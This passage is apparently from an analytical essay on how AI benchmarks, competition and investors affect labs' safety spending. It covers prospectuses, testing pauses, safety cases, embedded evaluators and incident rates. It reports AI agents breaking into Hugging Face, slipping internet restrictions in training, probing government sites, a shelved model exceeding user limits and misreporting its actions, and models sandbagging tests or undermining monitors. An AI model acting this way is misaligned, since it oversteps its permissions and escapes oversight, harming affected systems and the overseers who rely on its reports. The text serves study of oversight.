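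Prices set in private funding rounds are even harder to interpret. Anthropic raised $65 billion in May 2026 at a valuation of $965 billion, which put it ahead of OpenAI for the first time, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026). Investors had seen its models' scores, but they had also seen its sales grow very quickly, so it is hard to tell how much the scores affected the price.

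Later changes in valuation seem more closely tied to revenue. Yeni Şafak reports that Anthropic's valuation fell from $2 trillion in mid-August to about $1.5 trillion in late October, as revenue growth slowed in the third quarter. Mowshowitz notes on thezvi that the company's valuation on prediction markets fell by only about 4% in response to the third-quarter figure, and thinks investors already knew about its difficulties. A competitor's strong launch in September could also explain part of the decline.

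Even if investors react to misleading figures, they can't easily change safety spending by voting, because Anthropic's founders collectively control a single special share with 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters. The company also didn't urgently need their money. It had almost $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, before a stock market listing that raised another $81 billion. Investor pressure on safety at Anthropic is therefore speculative for now, although a long fall in the share price could make it harder to raise money later.

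### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's draft prospectus is better evidence of commercial pressure than any share price, because in it the company describes that pressure directly. *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) reports from the draft that new models drive customers' usage and therefore revenue. Anthropic called a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases "inherent to remaining at the frontier of AI development".

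Falling behind would be expensive for Anthropic because much of its spending is fixed. Since late 2025 it has committed at least $417 billion to renting chips and servers, which it owes however its business performs. Spread evenly over ten years, that is about $42 billion a year, more than the roughly $35 billion it earned in the 12 months to September. Meanwhile, customers who pay by usage can leave at any time. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports Anthropic's warning that slower-than-expected growth could strain its finances. According to Mowshowitz, the company also tells investors that it will lose to its rivals unless it gets AI to improve AI.

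Anthropic describes safety work as "resource-intensive" and says that it has to divide limited funds among safety, computing power and staff. It calls the returns on its safety investment unclear. According to Yeni Şafak, it also warns that its safety measures may slow its models' improvement relative to rivals without such limits. In terms of the two-task model described earlier, the company is telling investors that safety and capability compete, and that it doesn't know how much customers will pay for safety.

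Anthropic's IPO filing also gives investors reasons to pay for safety. Anthropic expects the market to reward reliable and secure systems, and it warns that a serious incident at any leading developer could damage the whole industry, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. It also admits that new models may arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them. In *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, David Hsu of the Wharton School told CBS News that Anthropic is asking investors to fund a race "while acknowledging that capability could outpace safety".

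Risk factors warn about what could happen, and companies have legal reasons to include as many as they can. The prospectus shows that Anthropic's managers recognise a trade-off between safety and speed, but not that they have cut safety work because of it. The pressure it describes also doesn't require a faulty metric, since customers who prefer the newest model would create the same pressure even if they judged every model perfectly.

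### OpenAI's code red and shorter tests

In December 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" and told staff to focus on improving ChatGPT. Google's Gemini 3 had just beaten GPT-5 on important benchmarks, and the Gemini app had reached 650 million monthly users. According to the newsletter *AI Roundup 147*, OpenAI reportedly shelved work on advertising, shopping agents and a personal assistant, temporarily moved staff between teams and held daily calls to speed up development.

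This is probably the clearest case of a developer moving resources after a rival's figures improved. But the projects known to have lost resources were commercial, and any effect on safety teams is speculative. ChatGPT may also have needed improvement, in which case the figures gave OpenAI accurate information. That same week, Google, whose figures had caused the alarm, released its Gemini 3 Deep Think model, which it had delayed for safety evaluations.

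Reports of shorter testing bear more directly on safety. In April 2025 Cristina Criddle reported in the *Financial Times* (*OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time*) that OpenAI had given staff and outside groups only days to evaluate its latest models, down from months previously. Her sources, eight people familiar with the testing, attributed this to pressure to release models quickly and stay ahead of competitors. OpenAI replied that automated tests and other improvements had made its evaluations faster, and that it balanced speed and thoroughness well.

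Both accounts could be true. Testing time is only a proxy for the amount of testing, since a computer can run more scenarios in a day than a person could in a year. But automated tests check for problems that somebody has already thought of, and people trying out a model need time to notice anything else. The GPT-4o release showed the danger of setting aside testers' doubts. To tell whether OpenAI's testing got worse, outsiders would need to know how many problems each method found and how long it took.

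The report's support for the claim that competition shortened testing comes from unnamed people who were in a position to know. The claim that misleading benchmarks were to blame is speculative, because a company that wants to release a model before its rivals has the same reason to hurry whether or not the published scores are accurate.

### Anthropic's changing promises

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, sets out the safeguards the company promises at each level of dangerous capability. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that the company dropped a 2023 promise to define its fourth safety level, ASL-4, by the time it reached the third. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with third-level protections before it had defined the fourth level in the promised detail.

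Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was out of date, that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels work, and that its current policy defines the capabilities that would require ASL-4. Obsolete responds that the original promise also covered the tests that would give early warning of those capabilities. No benchmark score explains the change. Writing rules for models that don't exist yet is hard, and a company may simply fail to do it in time.

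The same release is a documented case of a test result increasing safety work. Claude Opus 4 was the first Anthropic model to trigger the third level of protection, after evaluators found that it might help novices build biological weapons. Anthropic had a written policy that required more protection for models with dangerous abilities, so the high score made the model more expensive to release.

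A more important change came in February 2026. Anthropic had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would no longer do so without a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). This made a safety decision depend partly on how Anthropic compared with its rivals.

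A serious argument for the condition is that the world may be no safer if one careful developer stops and a careless one takes the lead. Amodei (2026) argues more broadly in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that refusing to build AI "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". But every developer can reason this way, and if they all do, none of them will pause.

The new policy also gives metrics a possible role in safety decisions, because someone has to estimate Anthropic's lead. In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 came first on the Artificial Analysis index but seventh in the overall Arena votes, so whether Anthropic was ahead depended on the metric. If Anthropic relied on a score that understated its lead, it might rule out a pause that its policy would have allowed. Nobody has documented such a mistake. It is also speculative to say that a flawed metric caused the policy change itself,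 since the existence of strong competitors would explain it.

### David Robinson's account of OpenAI

David Robinson resigned from OpenAI in October 2026 after three and a half years. He had led the drafting of its current Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for dangerous capabilities, and overseen the safety reports on 12 major launches. In an essay for *The Atlantic*, he wrote that OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next" without enough care, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*. He wanted the company to run more like a nuclear power plant or a busy airport.

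According to Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*, OpenAI answered that it makes sure its models "don't become more capable than we can safely manage and secure", and that it pauses training or holds models back when necessary. It also said it was working with more outside evaluators and improving its monitoring during training.

Robinson had unusually direct knowledge of how launches affected safety work, and some of his colleagues supported him. Mowshowitz quotes many responses on thezvi. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI agreed that safety practices from other fields were not well enough established in AI. Miles Brundage regrets helping to spread the idea of "iterative deployment" (releasing models early and learning from the results). He now objects to developers releasing models with known flaws, because that speeds up launches without teaching them anything. An OpenAI employee who writes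 as roon defended the approach, arguing that if AI has become too dangerous to scale much further, developers will have learned this through iterative deployment.

Robinson's explanation is mainly cultural. He describes a company full of successful, very confident people who expect to solve problems as they come up, and says he never met a colleague there with experience of keeping aircraft or reactors safe. Overconfident engineers would be a problem even with perfect benchmarks. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* adds that he considered changing the company from inside, but thought the pace made it nearly impossible. It is plausible at best that launch metrics contributed to that pace.

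He also doubts that money is the main constraint on alignment. On *The Ezra Klein Show* he called alignment a problem of science and said of researchers, "we don't know how". If he is right, a developer could double its alignment budget and make little progress until researchers have better ideas. A delay might then be more useful than extra spending, because it would give researchers time to find those ideas.

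### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI's largest safety decisions of 2026 followed incidents. In July it found that its agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused some reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, as it explained in *Path to Astra* (2026). Less than a week after restarting the run, it began releasing GPT-6 Astra.

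A second pause followed in September. According to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), OpenAI stopped training its most capable models, and any evaluation or use of them that involved tools, after an agent in training got around restrictions on internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. The Associated Press instead connected the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. Either way, OpenAI was reacting to what its models had done, so the pause can be explained without a benchmark score.

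By contrast, internal tests influenced OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI had planned to release the model in October, but in the tests it did not reliably stay within the limits users had set, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* also reports that OpenAI's researchers had raised concerns and that the company weighed the model's capability against its unauthorised behaviour. The tests gave the researchers evidence, and their concerns made the results harder to ignore, so it is hard to measure how much each affected the decision.

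This is a documented case of bad safety results stopping a profitable release. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra about seven weeks later, so the decision did not keep it out of the market for long. The summer's incidents probably also made the decision easier, because a company that has just had to explain a break-in has more reason to take a worrying test seriously.

Regulation seems to have mattered less. The White House accord, in which six companies promised to regulate themselves, came after OpenAI had announced both pauses and had shelved the model. OpenAI may still have reasonably hoped to prevent stricter rules, but this is speculation.

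### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026 Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced that the company would postpone the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mostly from teams that train and run its models. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that it was now moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders. This second group is roughly 2% of the company, which had about 5,300 employees in September, but probably a larger share of the people able to do such work.

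Anthropic also postponed the general release of some advanced models and limited its own use of one while testing continued, according to IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work*. The company plans to try waiting 14 days before it uses a newly trained frontier model to help build a stronger one. Smaller research projects are continuing. Amodei says Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

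Amodei said that no incident or credible concern about one had prompted the delay, and that Anthropic wanted to hold itself to a higher standard. Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace* reports that in September he had given two broader reasons for slowing down: AI was speeding up AI research, and the attack on Hugging Face had shown how badly agents could behave. An incident at a rival therefore influenced his thinking, even if none at Anthropic caused this delay.

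The first reason rests partly on measurements. On 5 November, METR published an estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. If that estimate or the company's own figures persuaded Amodei, a capability metric led to more safety investment. This is plausible, but Anthropic disclosed the delay before METR published its estimate, so the published figure can't have been the original cause. METR had been working inside the company since August, though, and may have shared its impressions earlier.

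Staff pressure is another plausible cause of the delay. Wang and Soni report that the safety researcher Jacob Coxon had left Anthropic with a public warning, and that his former colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance of AI killing humans within a decade at more than 10%. Tech Trenches also describes protesters outside the company's offices. No law required the delay, and Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, presents Anthropic's measures as voluntary first steps towards legislation he wants.

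Tech Trenches doubts how much the delay means. Nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original date or will see training start, and Anthropic decides when its safeguards are good enough. It also kept releasing models for sale, including Opus 5.5 in September and Fable 5.2 in November. The writer still believes Anthropic postponed something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. That seems right. The claim that there was a delay is well supported, but the figures for its length and cost are Anthropic's own estimates.

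Amodei calls six weeks substantial because US developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic has accepted longer delays before. Amodei wrote in October that the company had held back Claude Mythos from February to June and probably lost much of a several-month lead. He also told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic had delayed the first version of Claude by about six months because the technology was new and the company wasn't sure of its safety properties. In that case, a lack of good safety measurements made Anthropic more cautious. A reassuring but unreliable test might have led it to release the model sooner.

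The timing of the latest delay also fits the February policy. When Anthropic disclosed the delay in October, Mowshowitz thought Opus 5.5 was clearly the best model available. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, a developer with a lead can give up some of it and stay ahead. Favourable capability figures may therefore have made the delay easier to accept, although Anthropic hasn't said so.

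Amodei believes that competition can also push developers towards safety. He asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says that those companies then become much more interested in it. Mowshowitz likes the idea but notes that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may exaggerate how much the practice mattered to them, which would mislead rival employers (thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). Recruits' stated reasons are a proxy metric too, but in this case the error would lead to more safety spending.

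### Grants, prizes and laws

Some funders tie money to benchmark results. The 2024 ARC Prize offered a grand prize to entrants who scored 85% on its reasoning puzzles within strict computing limits, and nobody won it. Such a prize pays for capability, and it would affect safety only if it attracted people who would otherwise have worked on safety. There seems to be no evidence on whether the ARC Prize did.

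Safety funders have more often paid people to build tests. The Center for AI Safety's SafeBench competition offered $250,000 in prizes for new safety benchmarks, and Anthropic's grant programme for wellbeing evaluations works similarly. Such funding doesn't reward a developer for scoring well, but it can still go to the wrong work if the judges choose a benchmark that mostly measures capability, as about half of the benchmarks Ren and colleagues studied did.

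The European Union's AI Act ties legal duties to proxy metrics. It presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities, and so poses a systemic risk, if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of computer arithmetic). The European Commission can also designate models below that threshold, using criteria in Annex XIII that include benchmark results, the number of registered users and whether the model has at least 10,000 business users in the EU. Developers of models in either group must assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

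Under this rule, a higher capability or usage figure brings more safety duties, whereas critics of benchmarks usually fear the reverse. The rule also gives a developer near the threshold a reason to make its model look weaker or less popular. The effect on spending is unknown. Most leading developers already tested their models before the Act applied to them, so the Act can't account for all their testing since then.

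Amodei's proposals for US law would give measurements even more influence. He wants regulators to be able to block the training or use of models that reach certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety. Tech Trenches reports that Anthropic had earlier promoted a much narrower draft bill. Under it, only the Commerce Department could have asked a court to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. That threshold doesn't depend on benchmark scores, but officials would still need a way to predict the harm.

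Mowshowitz supports mandatory risk reports but expects a determined company could game them. He says Anthropic already has one safety framework for California's law and another that it really uses. If that is accurate, a legal duty can produce paperwork without changing how much a company spends on safety.

### Separating bad metrics from competition

Even if every benchmark were perfectly accurate, a developer might cut its testing short to avoid losing customers by releasing its model a month after a rival's. Evidence that a developer hurried is therefore not evidence that a bad metric was the cause. To blame the metric, one has to show that the developer would have decided differently with an accurate one.

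The distinction can be written as an equation. Let *t* be how far a developer's model is really ahead of its rivals, and let *e* be the error in its published lead. If *s* is the developer's safety spending, then over some period

Δ*s* = *a* + *b*Δ*t* + *k*Δ*e* + other causes

where Δ means a change, *a* is the general trend, *b* is the effect of real competition and *k* is the effect of errors in the metric. Better metrics would remove the *k*Δ*e* term but leave *b*Δ*t* untouched. Almost all the cases above mix the two, because a launch changes a developer's real position and its published score on the same day.

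Researchers could separate them by looking for days when a score changed but the model did not, possibly including METR's correction to its time horizons and OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified. If developers that lost an apparent lead this way then shortened their safety tests, while unaffected developers did not, *k* would probably be above zero. If only customers and investors reacted, the metric would have misled them without changing safety work.

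Such a study needs records that developers mostly keep private. Monthly figures for the staff time and computing power used for safety work would help, as would the planned and actual length of testing for each model. Dated records of who shortened or extended a test, and why, would be even more useful. Outside evaluators working inside the companies could collect these records, though Mowshowitz complains that developers have not given them all the promised access.

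Small effects would be hard to detect even with full records. Suppose safety's share of a developer's spending normally varies with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, and an unfavourable correction to a score cuts it by 1 point. A comparison of one month before with one month after would need about 63 independent corrections to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. Far fewer have occurred. Comparing more months before and after each correction would reduce the number needed, but would also allow more time for other events to affect spending.

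An experiment would be quicker. Researchers could give people who approve releases a file on an imaginary model and ask how many weeks of further testing they would allow. Every copy would contain the same safety results and the same information about the model's usefulness, but half would show it in first place on a leaderboard with a known flaw and half would show it in fourth. A difference between the groups would show that the ranking affected their judgment. People may be more patient in an exercise than when a rival is about to launch, so researchers would still need to check the result against the records of real releases.

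## What could be measured in place of a safety score?

People who distrust safety scores can improve the tests, count the harms models cause in use, demand a full argument from the developer that a model is safe, ask outsiders to judge its safety, or look at what insurers charge. All of these methods are used somewhere, but most are new to AI.

### Tests that weigh likelihood and severity

Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and made ten recommendations for designing them. These include listing the risks a test leaves out, justifying any severity scale, looking for failures nobody has predicted, and recording the exact model, prompts and grader. They also recommend testing models in conditions closer to real use, since 68% of the benchmarks use single, isolated exchanges.

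Another recommendation is to add a safety margin, as engineers do when they build a bridge to carry more than its expected load. A tester would treat the measured failure rate as a minimum and multiply it by the margin. With a margin of ten, a model that fails 0.1% of the time in testing should have safeguards suited to a 1% failure rate. Nobody knows yet how large the margin should be.

Yu and colleagues tested their ideas on a small benchmark of how chatbots respond to American teenagers with mental health problems. They weighted each problem by how common and severe it is, then estimated how many teenagers take such problems to each chatbot. In scenarios involving a suicide attempt that caused injury, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 both responded inadequately 12.5% of the time. Sol's estimated burden of potential harm was still about 14 times as large, mainly because the researchers estimated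 that ChatGPT gets 59% of the use and Claude 3%. Per conversation, Sonnet's estimated burden was higher. A health agency would need the total to decide which company to call first, but the per-conversation figure is the one a parent needs when choosing a chatbot.

The estimates are rough. The automated grader agreed exactly with an expert on only 77% of 30 sampled answers, and the results don't show how many teenagers came to harm. Developers have the best data on what users ask, but a developer that supplied the weights could make dangerous requests look rarer than they are. It could also train on the published prompts to improve its results, though keeping some prompts private would make this harder.

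Reporting harmful answers alongside needless refusals stops a model from scoring well by refusing everything, but it doesn't show which of two models is better when each does better on one measure. Suppose one request in 1,000 is dangerous. Model A answers 5% of dangerous requests and refuses 4% of harmless ones, while model B answers 1% and refuses 10%. Over a million requests, B gives 40 fewer harmful answers and about 60,000 more needless refusals, so B is the better choice only if a harmful answer is more than about 1,500 times as bad as a needless refusal. A harmful answer could plausibly be that bad if it gives instructions for a biological weapon, but probably not if it is a rude joke.

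Funders can also choose tests whose results general capability doesn't already explain, as Ren and colleagues recommend. One way to do this is to adjust the score:

adjusted safety = safety score − score expected from a model of the same capability

If a model scores 80 and equally capable models typically score 78, the developer gets credit for two points instead of 80. A developer could game this by making its model do badly on the capability tests, which would lower the expected score. An adjusted score also still covers only one kind of safety. In one of OpenAI's tests of computer use, misaligned outcomes fell from 18.8% for Sol to 3.4% for GPT-6 Astra, but Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*.

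### Incident and near-miss rates

Airlines and regulators judge the safety of flying largely by what happens to real flights. The equivalent for AI is

incident rate = number of incidents / exposure

An incident is an event in which a model causes harm or does something unauthorised. A near miss is an incident that a safeguard or luck prevented. Exposure is the amount of use in which an incident could have happened, measured, for example, in tasks, conversations or hours of an agent's work.

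The choice of exposure can greatly change the result. Anthropic found four cases in which its models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. It searched roughly 481 million transcripts, so the rate was about one in 120 million. But its first search found three of the cases among about 141,000 transcripts, or one in 47,000. The lower rate describes Claude's work as a whole, while the higher rate is closer to the risk of the activity that went wrong.

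Incident data can expose problems that nobody thought to test for. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built for long tasks that, when staff used it, failed in new ways that the pre-release tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests and added monitoring before restoring limited use.

A model that never fails in testing may still fail many times a day in wide use. If it completes *n* independent runs without a failure, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is about 3/*n*. After 3,000 clean runs, that limit is about 1 in 1,000, which would mean 1,000 failures a day at a million runs a day. To support a limit of one failure a day, the model would need about three million clean runs.

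Even that assumes the runs are independent. If a tester repeats 30 scenarios 100 times each, a model that handles a scenario well once will probably do so again. The effective number of runs is

*n* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*)

where *n* is the total, *k* is the number of repeats per scenario and *ρ* is the correlation between repeats. With a correlation of only 0.1, the 3,000 runs are worth about 275, and the upper limit on the failure rate rises to roughly 1 in 90.

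Incident counts also depend on how hard people look for incidents. Suppose one developer has 100 incidents per million tasks but notices only 20% of them, while another has 40 and notices 90%. If both report everything they notice, the first reports 20 and the second 36, so the safer developer looks almost twice as dangerous. When OpenAI extended its monitoring after the attack on Hugging Face, it made a higher incident count more likely even if its models behaved no worse. A developer that wants a low rate can monitor less, define incidents narrowly or add millions of trivial tasks to the total.

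Counting near misses gives staff more data than counting only successful break-ins, because attempts are more common. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* on thezvi, Mowshowitz wants developers to record an incident whenever a model attempts something forbidden, even if a safeguard stops it or the model gives up for strategic reasons. People will report more near misses if they don't fear punishment. For that reason, NASA, rather than the aviation regulator, runs the confidential reporting system that American aviation has had since 1976.

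Past rates may not hold for the next model, which will have different abilities and perhaps different users. For example, a good record for GPT-6 Astra would have been a poor guide to the shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's head of safety systems, whom Mowshowitz quotes from the *Wall Street Journal*, said the newer model was less honest with users about what it had done.

Developers already publish some incidents, and the European Union's AI Act requires them to report serious ones for the most capable models. But monitoring enough activity to calculate reliable incident rates is expensive. OpenAI's monitoring system inspects a model's internal activity as the model writes each token and passes suspicious cases to automated investigators. The system adds an estimated 20% to the computing power needed for the work it monitors, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training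 run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

### Safety cases

A safety case is meant to support the whole decision to train or release a model, whereas a test result or incident rate supports only part of it. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The developer usually writes the case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that developers should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough.

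On 29 September 2026 OpenAI published guidelines for making a safety case before reinforcement learning on its most advanced models. The guidelines are based on alignment, containment and monitoring, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. If the overall claim is that a training run is unlikely to cause serious harm, the measures in the guidelines would support it roughly as follows.

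| Claim | Argument | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The model is unlikely to attempt harm | Training doesn't reward cheating, and graders penalise it | Reviews of training data, alignment tests, checks on whether the model recognises tests |
| If it tries, it can't get out | The model runs in a sandbox on secured infrastructure | Attempts by partly trained versions of the model to break out |
| If it gets out, staff can stop it in time | A live monitor alerts someone on call and can pause the run | Tests of the monitor, and transcripts that nobody can edit |

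With this structure, readers can see which claim a new fact undermines. For example, an agent got around OpenAI's internet restrictions on 20 September, nine days before the guidelines came out, and that would have refuted the second claim. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that the training pause that followed lasted 11 days.

Several layers of protection protect much less if they can fail together. If each of the three claims has a 10% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, all three will be wrong 0.1% of the time. Suppose there is also a 2% chance that the model can recognise tests well enough to distort all the evidence. The chance that all three claims are wrong then rises to about 2.1%, which is 21 times as high. A safety case that multiplies small probabilities needs evidence that the failures are independent.

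The kind of argument developers make for a model's safety should also change as models improve. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) starts with the argument that a model is totally unable to cause a catastrophe, then turns to the argument that control measures are strong enough to prevent one. Developers can use the first argument only while a model is weak. Anthropic has sketched safety cases for a harder hypothetical situation, in which developers can't rule out that the model could deliberately do badly on tests or undermine its monitors.

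The main objection to safety cases is that developers can argue towards the conclusion they want. A company that has reserved the computers for a training run has a strong reason to find the evidence sufficient. This has happened in other industries. A Nimrod, a British military aircraft, had a safety case when it caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006 and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe and had treated the work as paperwork.

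OpenAI's guidelines include some protection against this. Staff should write dissents, imagining that the run has gone wrong and explaining why, and the safety case should list the remaining risks. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, the head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist should each be able to veto a run, and the managers in charge should answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. But all these people work for OpenAI. Mowshowitz would also give vetoes to the board and technical staff. He thinks the full list would be far better than current practice, but still not enough for a sufficiently advanced AI.

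The September guidelines did not cover the use of models inside OpenAI or by customers. By 18 November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use and then to release, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). The company says the new requirements slow its releases. It calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can soon be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

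Somebody also has to decide when a developer needs new evidence. OpenAI has proposed that companies prove their safeguards are adequate whenever a model is about to pass a set level of capability, as InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports. It would define the levels mainly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ)

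where *N* is the number of tokens and *p*ᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that gives every correct token a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8, and a better one that gives each 1/4 has a perplexity of 4.

Perplexity is easy to calculate, but it is another proxy metric. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that the values are hard to compare between laboratories and don't reflect the gains models make by reasoning step by step. Outsiders can't verify OpenAI's published values because they come from its internal code. A developer could stay below a threshold by improving a model's reasoning instead of its predictions.

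### Embedded evaluators and audits

Outsiders can check a safety case if they also see the evidence the developer left out. In September 2026 Amodei promised to embed independent evaluators in Anthropic with access similar to an employee's, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same.

Outside testing before release was already common, but the testers often saw too little. The UK's AI Security Institute needed six hours of expert work to find a way past all of GPT-5.5's cybersecurity safeguards. OpenAI says it fixed the problem, but the institute couldn't properly check the final version, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI also tested each other's public models in 2025, and Anthropic found some sycophancy in both companies' models, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models*. Rivals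 know the technology well, but they may hesitate to criticise a company that will soon be testing their own models.

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. On thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz sets out the terms:

| Evaluator | What it will examine | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
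| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers; some public findings |

Apollo's work fits a safety case especially well because it will test specific claims, for example that training did not reward subversion and that monitors would detect the reasoning behind subversion. Transluce will also see safety case documents.

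Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements and thinks well of the evaluators, but he says the agreements fall well short of Altman's promise. The evaluators can't read the company's Slack messages, and OpenAI limits which staff they may speak to. None of the four evaluators will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence from its reports, though not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. Apollo can't publish anything it learns only from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it.

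A clean report is less informative when the evaluator had limited access. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a developer has a serious hidden problem. If an evaluator with full access would find such a problem 80% of the time, a clean report cuts the chance to about 5%. If restricted access lowers the detection rate to 30%, a clean report cuts the chance only to 15%. Readers therefore need to know what the evaluators could see as well as what they found. Even with good access, researchers often can't predict from tests how a model will behave elsewhere, as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports.

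Anthropic chose Faculty, part of the consultancy Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic pays for the work and already ran a joint business group with Accenture, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that no one who has other significant business with a laboratory should be its embedded evaluator. An evaluator that depends on a company for other contracts can lose those contracts as well as its fee if it publishes bad news. Anthropic is also discussing pilots with non-profits that would pay for the work themselves.

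The right to publish has also been in dispute. As late as 5 October, both companies wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. Anthropic says this doesn't describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it has worked with before decide what to publish. It keeps the right to approve reports by new evaluators. The companies do have reason to protect trade secrets, since someone who has seen one laboratory's training methods could be valuable to its rivals.

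Employees may also hesitate to talk to outside evaluators. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Whichever side is right, evaluators will learn less if employees fear losing their jobs.

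All these arrangements are voluntary, but Illinois law will require audits of the developers it covers starting in 2028. An auditor can check whether a company followed its safety plan, which is easier to establish than whether a model is safe. But a company can pass the audit by following a weak plan.

### Company scorecards

Scorecards grade the company instead of the model. The best-known is the AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. A panel of experts grades each company in several areas. In the July 2025 edition, Anthropic got the highest overall grade, a C+, but no company got better than a D for its plans to keep increasingly powerful AI under human control.

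Overall grades like these depend on how much weight each area gets. Suppose company A scores 80 for current practices and 40 for preparation for catastrophes, while company B scores 55 and 60. With equal weights, A scores higher overall, 60 to 57.5. If preparation counts for more than about 56% of the total, B scores higher. Neither weighting is simply correct, so someone who cares mainly about catastrophes should look at the preparation score and ignore the average.

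The companies supply some of the evidence. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI says that the US and UK AI safety institutes, METR, Apollo and Pattern Labs helped test its models. OpenAI doesn't say there how long each group had, and the *Financial Times* reported that spring that outside groups were getting only days. A company can raise its grade by publishing more policies and arranging more brief reviews, even if these don't change its decisions.

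Some scorecards measure only disclosure. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* notes that OpenAI describes some of its sources of training data but is unclear about exactly how it acquires the data. Disclosure helps outsiders investigate, but a company could publish everything about a dangerous model and get full marks for transparency.

### Insurance premiums

An insurer loses money if it underestimates a risk, which gives it a better reason to be accurate than a company grading its own safety. In simple terms,

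premium = expected claims + expenses + a charge for uncertainty

If insurers charged less for safer models, the difference would also show developers what their safety work was worth.

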